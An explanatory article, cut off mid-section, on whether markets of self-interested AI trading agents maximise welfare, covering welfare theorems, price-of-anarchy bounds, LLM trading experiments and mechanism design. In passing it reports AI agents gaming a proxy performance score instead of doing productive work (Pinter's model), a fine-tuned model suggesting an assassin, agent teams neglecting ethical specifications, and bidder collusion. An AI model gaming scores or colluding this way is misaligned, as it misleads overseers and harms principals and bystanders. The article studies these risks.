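# Do Self-Interested AI Agents in Markets Serve a Shared Objective?

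## What does it mean for a market of AI agents to serve a shared objective?

An AI agent in a market is a program that chooses actions such as bidding, setting a price, or accepting or rejecting an offer. Agents range from small learning algorithms that adjust a single price to language models with a brokerage account and software tools. Each trades on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, and its job is to earn that principal a return. When many agents trade, the market produces an outcome (who ends up with what, and at which prices) that no single principal chose. Asking whether the market serves a shared objective means choosing a measure of that outcome and asking how well the agents' separate efforts score on it.

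Software has traded on exchanges for decades, but retail customers have only recently begun handing their accounts to language models. Robinhood (2026), a US brokerage, opened its systems to customers' own agents in May 2026 and reported on 29 September that over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for them. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) put the company's user base at roughly 29 million, so about one user in two hundred had opened such an account. The agents call Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, but many of those tools supply market data, so not every call is a trade. By default, the built-in agents that Robinhood announced on 29 September need the customer's approval for every trade.

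Professional firms have given AI less authority. Mercer's *AI is boosting asset managers' investment operations* (2026) reports a February survey of 131 asset managers, in which about 55% had put AI into at least one investment process but only 5% gave it autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over recommendations or trades. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) found that traders in November still expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Crypto executives expect faster change. The head of the analytics firm Nansen told Ang that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028.

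### Three measures of a good outcome

Economists describe a participant's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the participant prefers. In the examples below, utility is measured in money, so a buyer who values an item at 10 and pays 7 has a utility of 3. A mechanism is the set of rules that turns bids or messages into trades and payments, such as an exchange's rule for matching orders. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium isn't necessarily good for anyone, so judging the outcome requires a separate measure.

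The most common measure is total welfare, the sum of everyone's gains, including those of people who took no part in the trade. Another is price accuracy, or how closely a price matches what a thing is worth given all the information spread among the traders. For a contract that pays 1 if some event happens, the accurate price is the event's probability. A designer can also build a market for a particular task and judge it by how well it accomplishes that task. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls agent markets designed around a collective goal "mission economies". In one of its scenarios, research agents from different organisations pay one another for data, simulators and laboratory tools.

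A market can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a designer must split ten hours of computing time equally between two users, one of whom gains 5 from each hour and the other 2. The equal split yields 35 in total, while giving every hour to the first user would yield 50. Researchers call this loss of 15 the price of fairness. Similarly, a designer who must keep a medicine's price under a ceiling deliberately gives up accurate prices.

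Consumers can also be better off when agents represent their preferences less accurately. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, describes a model by Dai and Koh in which shopping agents choose somewhat differently from how their principals would. This distorts demand, but the distortion can lower market prices enough to leave consumers better off, even after accounting for their agents' mistakes. The result doesn't establish what happens to total welfare once sellers' losses are included.

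### One trade and two gaps

Suppose a seller can make an item at a cost of 4, a buyer values it at 10, and their agents agree on a price of 7. Each principal gains 3. Their joint surplus is 6, the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price only determines how they split it. Now suppose that making the item harms a neighbour by 8. Both traders still gain and both agents have done what their principals wanted, but total welfare has fallen by 2. This difference between the principals' private gains and the shared objective is called the collective gap.

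A trade can also fail when the neighbour is unaffected, if the buyer's agent has misread its principal. The agent believes the purchase is worth 10 to the buyer, but it is worth only 3. At the same price of 7, the buyer loses 4 and the seller gains 3, so together they are worse off by 1. The delegation gap is this difference between what an agent pursues and what its principal wants.

| Buyer's true value | Agent's reading | Harm to neighbour | Buyer | Seller | Total welfare |
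|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | none | +3 | +3 | +6 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | +3 | +3 | −2 |
| 3 | 10 | none | −4 | +3 | −1 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | −4 | +3 | −9 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 (if they trade) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that making an agent more faithful to its principal can lower total welfare. An agent that wrongly puts the value at 3 refuses to pay a seller whose cost is 4, so no trade happens and the neighbour is not harmed. If the agent gets the value right, the trade goes ahead, the neighbour is harmed, and total welfare falls from 0 to −2.

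Economists, lawyers and political scientists have long studied the delegation gap as the principal-agent problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains that this problem arises when someone delegates authority to another whose actions may not reflect the delegator's interests. AI researchers face the same problem, which they call value alignment, when the objective they give a system is an incomplete version of what they want from it. Most value alignment research concerns one system and the people it answers to.

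### Why faithful agents are not enough

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) puts the two problems into one model, which pairs each principal with one agent and scores every outcome separately for each of them. Control fails when an agent does not act on its principal's preferences. Cooperation fails when the agents do not work well together. The model has no bystanders like the neighbour above, so its cooperation problem covers only the part of the collective gap that falls on the principals, though that part is enough to do damage.

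Their running example has two self-driving cars, each choosing between a motorway worth 6 and a beach road worth 2. Congestion lowers each car's score by 3 if both take the motorway, and by 2 if both take the beach road. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does, because it gives 3 instead of 2 if the other car takes the motorway, and 6 instead of 0 if the other car takes the beach road. So both cars take the motorway. If the cars' scores match their passengers' wishes perfectly, the passengers then get 6 between them, whereas sending one car along the beach road would have given them 8.

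The loss can be much larger. Sourbut and colleagues prove that a game with two agents and two actions can have a single equilibrium that loses nearly all the welfare at stake, even though each agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and never makes a mistake. For example, suppose each principal gets 100 if both agents hold back and 1 if both grab. If only one agent grabs, its principal gets 101 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other agent does, an agent gets its principal one more by grabbing than by holding back. Both agents therefore grab, and the principals get a total of 2 instead of 200.

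They also derive a general upper limit on what the principals lose. It simplifies a good deal if every agent is perfectly faithful, perfectly competent, and measures gains on its principal's own scale. The loss in average welfare is then at most

(1 − C) × (W<sub>best</sub> − W<sub>eq</sub>)

Here W<sub>best</sub> is the highest average welfare of any outcome, and W<sub>eq</sub> is the average welfare in the worst equilibrium. C is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of the difference between them that the agents recover by working together through communication, commitments or institutions. For the two cars, the difference is 4 − 3 = 1. More faithfulness cannot reduce the loss any further at this point, and the remaining loss depends on C.

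Without the condition about scales, two agents could cooperate perfectly and still favour one principal. If one agent scores its principal's gains out of 100 and the other out of 10, maximising the sum of the scores gives the first principal's gains ten times the weight. The result is efficient in the weak sense that neither principal could do better without the other doing worse, but it may not have the highest total welfare.

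Experiments with language models outside markets fit this picture. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks set in a consultancy and a software company. The teams met the business goals better but kept less closely to the ethical specifications that the models' training was meant to instil. All the agents in a team worked for the same organisation, so the result is about combining agents and has little to do with rivalry between principals. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, discusses this study alongside several similar ones and argues that alignment has to be established afresh at each level of organisation. He concedes that none of the studies showed that its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The mathematical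 results therefore support the claim more firmly, because they assume perfect alignment and still derive the loss.

### What separate training changes

A developer who trains several agents as a team can give them a common reward, so that each scores higher when the group does better and lower when any member is harmed. Agents trained separately and serving different principals have no common reward. In the trade above, the neighbour's loss of 8 enters neither agent's score. Separately trained agents also lack shared conventions. For example, two agents with a common training history might come to use a round number to mean a final offer, while an agent from another developer would treat it as an opening bid.

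Learning is harder for an agent when its rivals are learning too. An agent that learns alone faces a stable environment. If a bid of 8 wins half the time today, it will win half the time tomorrow, so the agent can improve its estimate with practice. When rivals are also learning, they react to the bid of 8 and it stops winning. The agent then moves to 9, which makes the rivals' estimates out of date. Tomašev and colleagues describe such systems as deeply non-stationary. They add that perhaps nobody can see the state of the whole system, because different users and organisations control the agents. In their view, aligning a single agent in isolation is unrealistic once it has to deal with agents acting for other people, because someone must then decide what to do about competing interests.

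### Do theorems about human traders carry over?

Economics has well-known theorems on when traders seeking their own gain produce an efficient market. Hadfield and Koh advise against simply substituting AI agents for the traders in these theorems. There is some evidence in favour of the substitution, since several experiments have found that language models choose as if they maximised expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

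Hadfield and Koh think there is too little evidence on how models behave, and they cite work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that disputes whether language models have stable preferences. The September 2025 version of their survey also relied on poor test results, in which the top model of 2024 scored only 33% better than guessing on economic reasoning in strategic settings. Those results are now dated because models have become far more capable, and they warned in the survey that findings about one generation might not hold for the next. But progress on reasoning does not settle whether models' preferences are stable.

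Another reason is that agents respond to one another, so a slight departure from human behaviour can grow. Suppose one seller's agent always prices 1% below its rival. If the rival matches that price, prices fall by about 1% a round. If the rival instead prices 2% above it, that small difference reverses the trend, and prices rise by about 1% a round, doubling in about 70 rounds.

The agents' goals are also opaque. A developer specifying a reward, like someone drafting a contract, cannot foresee every contingency, so nobody can be sure what the trained agent is optimising. Hadfield and Koh cite a model that, after researchers fine-tuned it to write insecure code, also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.

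These points shift the burden of proof, but a theorem still holds wherever the agents' behaviour meets its assumptions. Hadfield and Koh name two conditions under which agents' misreadings of their principals would leave prices accurate. The market must be large, so that no single buyer moves the price much, and the errors must be independent and average out to zero. If half of a thousand shopping agents overvalue a lamp by 2 and the other half undervalue it by 2, the price should barely move. Independence looks more doubtful than market size. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, notes that the brokerage's customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Many rival accounts may therefore run on the same few systems and err in the same direction. Even where both conditions hold, they protect only the accuracy of the price, and the buyer whose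 agent paid 7 for something worth 3 has still lost 4.

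## When does trading for private gain maximise total welfare?

The best-known answer comes from the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. In a competitive equilibrium, every trader buys the best bundle of goods it can afford at the going prices, and supply equals demand for every good. By this theorem, every such equilibrium is Pareto efficient if traders cannot influence prices, they always want a little more of something, and there is a market for everything that affects their welfare (Perrier, 2026, *Post-AGI Economies*). An allocation is Pareto efficient when no other feasible allocation would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

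For the proof, suppose each trader starts with some goods, sells them at the going prices and spends the proceeds. Now suppose that dividing the same goods differently would make one trader, Ann, better off and nobody worse off.

- Ann's new bundle must cost more than she had to spend, or she would have bought it already.
- Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least what they had to spend. If one cost less, its owner could have bought it, spent the change on something extra, and ended up better off than in the equilibrium.
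- Added together, the new bundles therefore cost more than the whole stock is worth. But they contain only goods from that stock, so this is impossible.

### How AI agents affect the theorem's conditions

The proof does not hold if a trade has externalities, which are effects on people who took no part in it, like the neighbour who lost 8 in the earlier example. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models an externality that AI agents might create. Firms in the model give computing capacity to agents that value both the firm's profit and a proxy score, such as the result of a performance test that they can pass without doing the intended work. The agents can divert capacity from production to raise this score.

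Prices limit the agents' diversion of computing capacity to some extent. When agents divert more, workers have less useful computing, so firms want to hire less and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful computing more profitable at the margin, so agents have a reason to divert less. But Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the chance of a loss that hits all firms at once. This loss would reduce profits but not the proxy score, so diversion becomes more attractive as the loss becomes more likely. The economy can then have one equilibrium with little diversion and another with a lot.

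Each investor in AI capacity ignores its small effect on the common risk, so with a single sector, investors can install too much capacity. In Pinter's example with two sectors, they install too little in one, because more capacity there would raise prices in the other sector and draw its agents back to useful work. Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible parameter values, and the models' central estimates gave a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion. These estimates were guesses about a simplified economy, so they are weak evidence of how much diversion happens in practice.

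Agents could make price-taking more or less realistic. Hadfield and Koh expect AI shoppers to compare prices across many sellers, which should make it harder for any seller to charge more than its rivals. But a single system may end up making decisions for many firms. Pinter considers a controller like this that accounts for the effect of its choices on wages, and finds that putting more firms under it can increase or reduce diversion.

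The theorem also requires complete markets and buyers who know the quality of what they buy. Perrier cites work suggesting that AI can make it cheaper to enforce contracts and verify identities, though without guaranteeing a better equilibrium. Cheaper contracts could create markets for things now too small to be worth selling, such as an hour on someone's idle computer. A buyer's agent can also check a seller's record before paying, but a seller's agent can just as easily produce claims about quality that nobody can verify.

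Perrier's main concern is that economists usually assume, without saying so, that whoever makes a choice is also the one whose welfare counts. Where there is a delegation gap between agents and their principals, the proof shows only that the outcome is efficient by the agents' objectives. Perrier proves a version of the theorem that allows for delegation, but it requires principals to bear the cost of any such gap within their budgets, and prices or institutions to deal with manipulation. This version is more useful as a list of conditions that a market of agents would need to meet than as evidence that any market meets them.

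### Whose welfare counts most

Pareto efficiency is a much weaker standard than maximum total welfare. If one person owns everything and wants to keep it all, the allocation is Pareto efficient, because any transfer would leave the owner worse off.

In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi proved that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of consumption, which is the utility they would get from consuming one more unit. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) points out that if people have the same utility function and each extra unit adds less utility than the last, the wealthy get the highest weights, because an extra unit adds least to their utility.

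For example, suppose utility is the logarithm of consumption, so an extra unit adds roughly 1 divided by what a person already consumes. If one person consumes 90 and another 10, the extra unit adds roughly 1/90 to the richer person's utility and 1/10 to the poorer person's, so their Negishi weights are in the ratio 90 to 10. With these weights, the unit counts equally whoever gets it, and moving it from rich to poor does not raise the weighted sum of utilities. The unweighted sum would be highest if each consumed 50.

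Competitive trade does maximise total welfare if utility is measured in money and a unit of money counts the same for everyone, since all the weights are then equal. If some other outcome had a higher total, the people who gained from it could compensate those who lost and still come out ahead, so the original outcome would not have been Pareto efficient. The rest of this section uses total welfare in this sense. Its drawback is that an agent with a rich principal can outbid one whose principal needs the item more but has less to spend.

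### When private improvements raise a common function

The welfare theorem describes an equilibrium without explaining how traders get there. In some games, though, self-interest leads to an equilibrium step by step. In a potential game, whenever one agent changes its action, a single function of everyone's actions, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. Each selfish improvement therefore raises the potential. If there are finitely many outcomes, the agents cannot keep raising it forever, so a series of such improvements must end in an equilibrium.

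The two self-driving cars from the previous section are playing a potential game. The potential is the sum of the payoffs on each road, calculated as if the cars had arrived one at a time. On the motorway, the first car would get 6 and the second 3, which gives 9.

| Roads chosen | Cars' payoffs | Total welfare | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the beach road | 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 |
| One on each | 6 and 2 | 8 | 8 |
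| Both on the motorway | 3 and 3 | 6 | 9 |

If both cars start on the beach road, the first to switch gains 6 and the potential rises from 2 to 8. The other car then gains 1 by following, and the potential rises to 9. But this second switch lowers total welfare from 8 to 6, because the car already on the motorway loses 3. The cars have maximised a common function, the potential, which differs from total welfare. A toll equal to the loss each car imposes on the other would make the two equal.

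### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how far equilibria can fall short of the best outcome. It is the welfare of the worst equilibrium divided by the best achievable welfare. For the two cars it is 6/8, or 75%. A value of 100% would mean that every equilibrium is optimal.

The ratio can also be very low. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu et al., 2026) studies agents that divide their money between their own production and one another's products. Suppose each of two agents gets a benefit of 1 from a unit of money spent on itself and 10 from a unit spent on the other. Welfare is highest if they buy only from each other. But buying nothing from each other is also an equilibrium, because if only one agent starts buying, the money it spends never comes back to it. Welfare in that equilibrium is a tenth of the maximum.

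Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, gives a general method for ruling out such bad results. Let s be any outcome and o the best one, and write W for total welfare and u<sub>i</sub> for agent i's payoff. Imagine that each agent in turn switches to its part in the best outcome, o<sub>i</sub>, while all the others keep doing what they do in s. The game is smooth, with constants λ and μ, if the payoffs from these separate switches always satisfy

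Σ u<sub>i</sub>(o<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>−i</sub>) ≥ λW(o) − μW(s)

Here s<sub>−i</sub> stands for the actions of everyone except agent i. A high λ means that agents can secure much of the best outcome by each switching on their own, and a low μ means that the others' current behaviour does little to prevent this.

Now let s be an equilibrium. No agent gains by switching, so the agents' payoffs in s add up to at least the left-hand side above. If total welfare is at least the sum of the agents' payoffs, then

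W(s) ≥ Σ u<sub>i</sub>(s) ≥ Σ u<sub>i</sub>(o<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>−i</sub>) ≥ λW(o) − μW(s)

Adding μW(s) to both sides gives (1 + μ)W(s) ≥ λW(o), so welfare in every equilibrium is at least λ/(1 + μ) times the best achievable. The first step still holds if other people gain, such as a seller collecting revenue, but it fails if bystanders are harmed, as the neighbour was.

Suppose ten research agents each choose one problem to work on. One problem is worth 10 and nine others are worth 1 each, and agents that choose the same problem split its value. If all ten choose the big problem, each gets 1 and none can do better by switching, so this is an equilibrium with a welfare of 10. If each agent chose a different problem, welfare would be 19. Roughgarden shows that a class of games that includes this one is smooth with λ = μ = 1, which guarantees that any equilibrium achieves at least half of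 the maximum welfare. The equilibrium here achieves 10/19, or about 53%, and the ratio falls towards 50% as more agents and problems worth 1 are added and the value of the big problem rises to match the number of agents.

The guarantee weakens only gradually as agents fall short of their best choices. If each agent's payoff is at least 90% of what it could get by switching strategies, the research agents are still guaranteed at least about 47% of the maximum total welfare.

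### Learners that never reach equilibrium

Agents that learn while their rivals are also learning may never settle into an equilibrium. The smoothness bound still covers many of them, because its proof requires only that no agent would do better by switching to its part in the outcome that maximises total welfare. This condition can hold on average over many rounds without holding in any particular round.

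An agent's regret is the average payoff it would have got by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight, minus the average payoff it actually got. For example, if an agent earned 1.0 a round with varying bids, but would have earned 1.4 with the best fixed bid of 5, its regret is 0.4. A learning algorithm is no-regret if its regret approaches zero or falls below it as the rounds go on. Several simple algorithms achieve this whatever the other agents do.

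To extend the bound, apply the smoothness inequality to each round and average the results. The agents' actual payoffs may now fall short of the payoffs from switching, but by no more than R, the sum of their regrets. This gives

average welfare ≥ (λW(o) − R) / (1 + μ)

As R shrinks to zero, the guarantee returns to λ/(1 + μ). Roughgarden gives an example in which play need not settle. Four players each choose one of six resources, and each player's cost is the number of players on their resource. They can cycle forever through outcomes in which two of them share a resource, with an average cost of 1.5 per player, and no player would have done better with any fixed choice. If each had picked a different resource, every player's cost would have been only 1. The smoothness bound for games of this type limits the average cost to 2.5 times the minimum, and it also holds for this cycle.

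This result has two limits. First, regret compares an agent's payoff with what it would have earned by acting differently while its rivals' actions stayed the same. It therefore leaves out how rivals would have responded, which matters for collusion. Second, some games are not smooth. An example is a game in which agents build links to form a network and incur an infinite cost if it is disconnected. If one agent switches to its links in the best network while the others keep theirs, the network may become disconnected, so no finite constants satisfy the inequality.

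### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder would gain nothing by winning at its full value, so it bids less, by an amount that depends on the competition it expects. In a second-price auction, bidding one's true value is always a best choice, but the lower bids in a first-price auction can send the item to a bidder that values it less. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) gives an example in which one bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and the other's anything from 0 to 200. The first bidder is the weaker one, and because it faces tougher competition, it bids closer to its value. The paper's formulas imply that it bids about 55 when its value is 90, while the stronger bidder bids about 49 when its value is 120. With those values, the weaker bidder wins, and total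 welfare is 30 lower than if the stronger bidder had won.

Equilibrium bids are usually too hard to calculate, but a version of the smoothness argument gives a bound on welfare without them. Consider the bidder with the highest value, v, and suppose it bid v/2 instead of its usual bid. If it won, it would gain v/2. If it lost, someone else must have bid at least v/2, so the price in the original auction was also at least v/2. Either way, its gain from bidding v/2 plus the original price is at least v/2. In equilibrium the bidder expects to gain at least as much from its usual bid, and no other bidder expects a loss. Expected total welfare, which is the bidders' gains plus the seller's revenue, is therefore at least v/2, half of the maximum.

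Replacing the bid of v/2 with a carefully chosen random bid raises the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Roughgarden and colleagues show that this guarantee also holds for no-regret learners. It is the exact worst case when bidders' values are correlated, as they might be if the bidders' agents all appraise an item with the same model. For independent values, Jin and Lu (2022) proved in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* that the exact worst case in equilibrium is 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%, of the best achievable welfare.

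The 63% guarantee still holds when a seller auctions many items separately at the same time, provided that no item is valuable only in combination with another. Even then, bidders can fail to coordinate. Suppose two bidders each want one of two identical items, each worth 1 to either bidder, and can bid on only one. If each picks an item at random, they choose the same one half the time and the other goes unsold, so average welfare is 1.5 instead of 2. If a bidder needs a combination, such as a dataset and the computing time to process it, separate auctions can do much worse.

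### How much intelligence does a market need?

These bounds assume that agents pursue their own gain competently. Gode and Sunder (1993) tested what happens when traders are not trying to gain anything. They used a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith had shown that human traders in this kind of market approach the competitive price even though each knows only their own value or cost. Gode and Sunder replaced the humans with "zero-intelligence" programs that submitted random prices. One version could submit any price, even at a loss. In the other, buyers could not bid above their value and sellers could not ask below their cost.

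The ban on losses was enough to raise efficiency, the share of possible gains that traders realise, to nearly 100%. Human traders did about as well. The ban worked partly because every permitted trade creates a gain, and partly because random bidding tends to favour buyers who value the good more. If the ask is 4.50 and each buyer bids at random between 0 and their own value, a buyer with a value of 10 will meet the ask 55% of the time, and a buyer with a value of 5 only 10% of the time. Gode and Sunder concluded that the market's efficiency came largely from its rules, and much less from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. But *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) notes that the gains were distributed less well than among humans, as measured by profit dispersion, which is how far traders' profits differ from their equilibrium profits.

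Later work showed that the result depends on the market. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that zero-intelligence traders' average prices can be far from the equilibrium price if supply and demand are not mirror images of each other. For example, if there are more sellers than buyers and every seller has a cost of 4, the equilibrium price is 4, but sellers who ask random prices above their cost will push the average price higher. The market can still realise most of the gains from trade, even though its prices are inaccurate. Cliff then designed traders that could learn a little, called Zero Intelligence Plus. According to *Time Matters* (2021), these behaved like humans in all of Smith's original markets, whether symmetric or not. Gode and Sunder later included the shape of supply and demand in their own explanation of efficiency, in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient*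 (1997).

In the original experiment, traders also drew new random prices after each trade. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that without these new draws, avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the market efficient, and learning improves efficiency sharply. Good rules can therefore replace much of the intelligence traders would otherwise need, but which rules are good enough depends on the market.

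More capable traders don't necessarily do better. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) put language models into a market based on Smith's, with 11 buyers, 11 sellers and an equilibrium of six trades at $2.00. They ran ten five-round experiments per model.

| Traders | Average efficiency across the five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% to 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% to 83% |
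| GPT-5.4 | 36% to 67% |

The smallest model did best, though the experiment was not designed to isolate the effect of size, and newer models have since replaced all three. GPT-5.4 did worst because its agents kept improving their offers one cent at a time, waiting for a better price until the round ended. Each agent tried to keep as much profit as possible for its principal, and many made no trade. A round allowed at most 300 turns, so a longer round might have produced more trades.

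*Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) proves that the allocations and prices a repeated double auction keeps returning to are competitive equilibria, given some redistribution of wealth. But the proof assumes that agents bid the prices at which they would be indifferent between trading and not trading, so it does not cover agents that hold out for a better price, as GPT-5.4's did.

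## Can payment rules make honest bidding each agent's best choice?

GPT-5.4's agents held out for better prices because a trader's own offers affected what it paid or received. A designer can choose payment rules that remove this incentive. A mechanism is incentive compatible if reporting truthfully is each participant's best choice. In the strong version, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. In the weaker version, Bayesian incentive compatibility, it is best on average, provided the others are truthful too.

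### Why honesty is best in a second-price auction

Suppose three agents bid for one item, which is worth 10, 7 and 4 to their principals. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid truthfully, the first agent wins, pays 7 and gains 3.

No agent can do better than bidding its true value, v. If it wins, it pays p, the highest bid among its rivals, so its own bid affects only whether it wins.

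- If v is above p, winning brings a gain of v − p. A truthful bid secures this gain, any other bid above p earns exactly the same, and a bid below p forfeits it. The agent with a value of 10 faces a p of 7, so it gains 3 whether it bids 8, 10 or 100, but gains nothing if it bids 6.
- If v is below p, winning would bring a loss, and a truthful bid avoids it. The agent with a value of 7 could win only by bidding above 10, and it would then pay 10 for something worth 7.
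- If v equals p, the agent gains nothing whether it wins or loses.

This argument holds however the rivals chose their bids, so an agent does not need to predict those bids, as it would need to in a first-price auction.

### The revelation principle

By the revelation principle, any outcome that a mechanism reaches in equilibrium can also come from an incentive-compatible mechanism that asks participants for their values. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) outline the proof in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. A coordinator asks each participant for its value in confidence, works out what someone with that value would have done in the original equilibrium, and does it on the participant's behalf. If a participant could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained in the original mechanism by acting as if it had a different value, so the original strategies would not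 have been an equilibrium.

For example, if two bidders in a first-price auction have independent values, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, then in equilibrium each bids half its value. A coordinator could bid for them, using half of each reported value. A bidder with a value of 8 would report 8, because the coordinator would then bid 4, the same amount the bidder would have bid itself.

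The principle makes impossibility proofs much easier, because a proof that no incentive-compatible mechanism achieves a goal also shows that no mechanism achieves it in equilibrium.

### Charging agents for the losses they cause

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to any choice among outcomes. Each agent reports how much it values every outcome, and the mechanism picks the outcome x* with the highest total reported value. Agent i then pays

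max<sub>x</sub> Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> v<sub>j</sub>(x) − Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> v<sub>j</sub>(x*)

The first term is the most value the other agents could get without agent i, and the second is the value they get when it takes part. The payment is therefore the loss that agent i causes the others. In the auction above, the winner deprives the second agent of an item worth 7, so it pays 7. The losers pay nothing because their presence doesn't change what the others get.

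Subtracting this payment from agent i's own value gives its net gain:

Σ<sub>j</sub> v<sub>j</sub>(x*) − max<sub>x</sub> Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> v<sub>j</sub>(x)

The first term is now the total value for everyone, including agent i, and agent i's report cannot change the second term. Agent i therefore gains most when the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total value, which it does when agent i reports honestly.

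VCG also works when agents need combinations of items. Suppose one agent values a dataset and some computing time at 10 together, but at nothing separately. A second agent wants only the dataset, which it values at 7, and a third wants only the computing time, which it values at 4. The mechanism gives the items to the second and third agents, for a total value of 11. The second agent pays 6, because the others could get a total value of 10 without it but get only 4 with it. By the same reasoning, the third pays 3. One practical difficulty is that just 20 items form more than a million combinations.

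VCG can also account for harm to bystanders if they take part. In the earlier example, a trade gained the buyer and seller 6 between them but harmed a neighbour by 8. If the neighbour's agent reports this harm, the mechanism blocks the trade, which maximises total welfare. But the neighbour then has to pay 6 to avoid being harmed, because its participation deprives the traders of their gain.

### Difference rewards

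Around 2000, the computer scientists David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed a closely related idea for teams of learning programs. The designer has a global score G that depends on all the agents' actions, z. Each agent receives a difference reward, the change that it makes to this score:

D<sub>i</sub> = G(z) − G(z<sub>−i</sub>)

Here z<sub>−i</sub> means the same actions with agent i removed, or with its action replaced by a fixed default. Agent i cannot affect the second term, so whenever it raises its own reward, it raises the global score by the same amount. The agents are therefore playing a potential game whose potential is the global score.

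In the example of the two self-driving cars, the second car joins the first on the motorway if it maximizes its own payoff. If it maximizes its difference reward instead, with total welfare as the global score, it gets 6 − 6 = 0 for the motorway and 8 − 6 = 2 for the beach road, so it takes the beach road.

Rewarding every agent with the whole global score would align them too, but they would learn more slowly. In a team of a thousand, one agent might try something useful just as the others' actions lower the score. Subtracting the score the team would have got without that agent removes much of this noise. Agents can still get stuck if the score would rise only when two of them changed their actions together.

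VCG relies on agents to report their own values, whereas a designer using difference rewards must measure the global score and estimate what it would have been without each agent. Difference rewards therefore suit a team run by one organisation better than a market in which agents earn money for separate principals.

### Honest trade can require a subsidy

In an auction with one seller, VCG payments go to the seller and nobody has to add money. This changes when the buyer and seller both have private information. If the buyer's value is 10 and the seller's cost is 4, VCG charges the buyer 4, the cost of the trade to the seller, and pays the seller 10, the benefit of the trade to the buyer. Someone else has to supply the missing 6, which is the entire gain from the trade.

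Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other mechanism solves this problem. Their theorem applies when the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent, the ranges they can fall in overlap, and every number in each range is possible. No mechanism can then meet all of these conditions:

- honesty is best for each side if the other is honest;
- neither side expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider contributes money;
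- trade happens whenever the value exceeds the cost.

By the revelation principle, this covers the equilibria of every possible bargaining procedure, so more intelligent agents cannot negotiate their way around it.

Suppose the value and the cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If every worthwhile trade took place, the expected gain would be 1/6, and the smallest subsidy that would make this possible is also 1/6. Without a subsidy, the best mechanism trades only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. A positive gain of g has probability density 1 − g, so the expected gain is

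∫<sub>1/4</sub><sup>1</sup> g(1 − g) dg = 9/64

This is about 84% of the possible maximum of 1/6. The mechanism blocks about 44% of worthwhile trades, but these are the trades with the smallest gains.

A simple procedure achieves this optimum. Each side names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. If the value is 0.6 and the cost is 0.4, the buyer offers about 0.48 and the seller asks for about 0.52, so they miss a worthwhile trade.

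The result depends on its assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value for the item is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. The loss also tends to shrink in larger markets, where each trader has less influence on the price.

A designer who knows all the agents' payoffs may be able to influence their choices without spending anything. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) describes two firms choosing whether their negotiating agents will use ordinary language or a structured format. The firms get 5 and 3 if both choose language, 3 and 5 if both choose the structured format, and −2 each if their choices differ. The designer promises the first firm an extra 6 if it chooses language and the second does not. Language is now the first firm's best choice whatever the second firm does, so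 the second firm chooses it too, and the designer pays nothing.

### Coalitions and false identities

Incentive compatibility guarantees only that an agent cannot gain by lying on its own. In the auction with values of 10, 7 and 4, the second agent could agree with the first to stay out. The first would then pay 4 instead of 7, and the two could share the saving. The seller would receive less, but total welfare would not change because the item would still go to the agent that valued it most.

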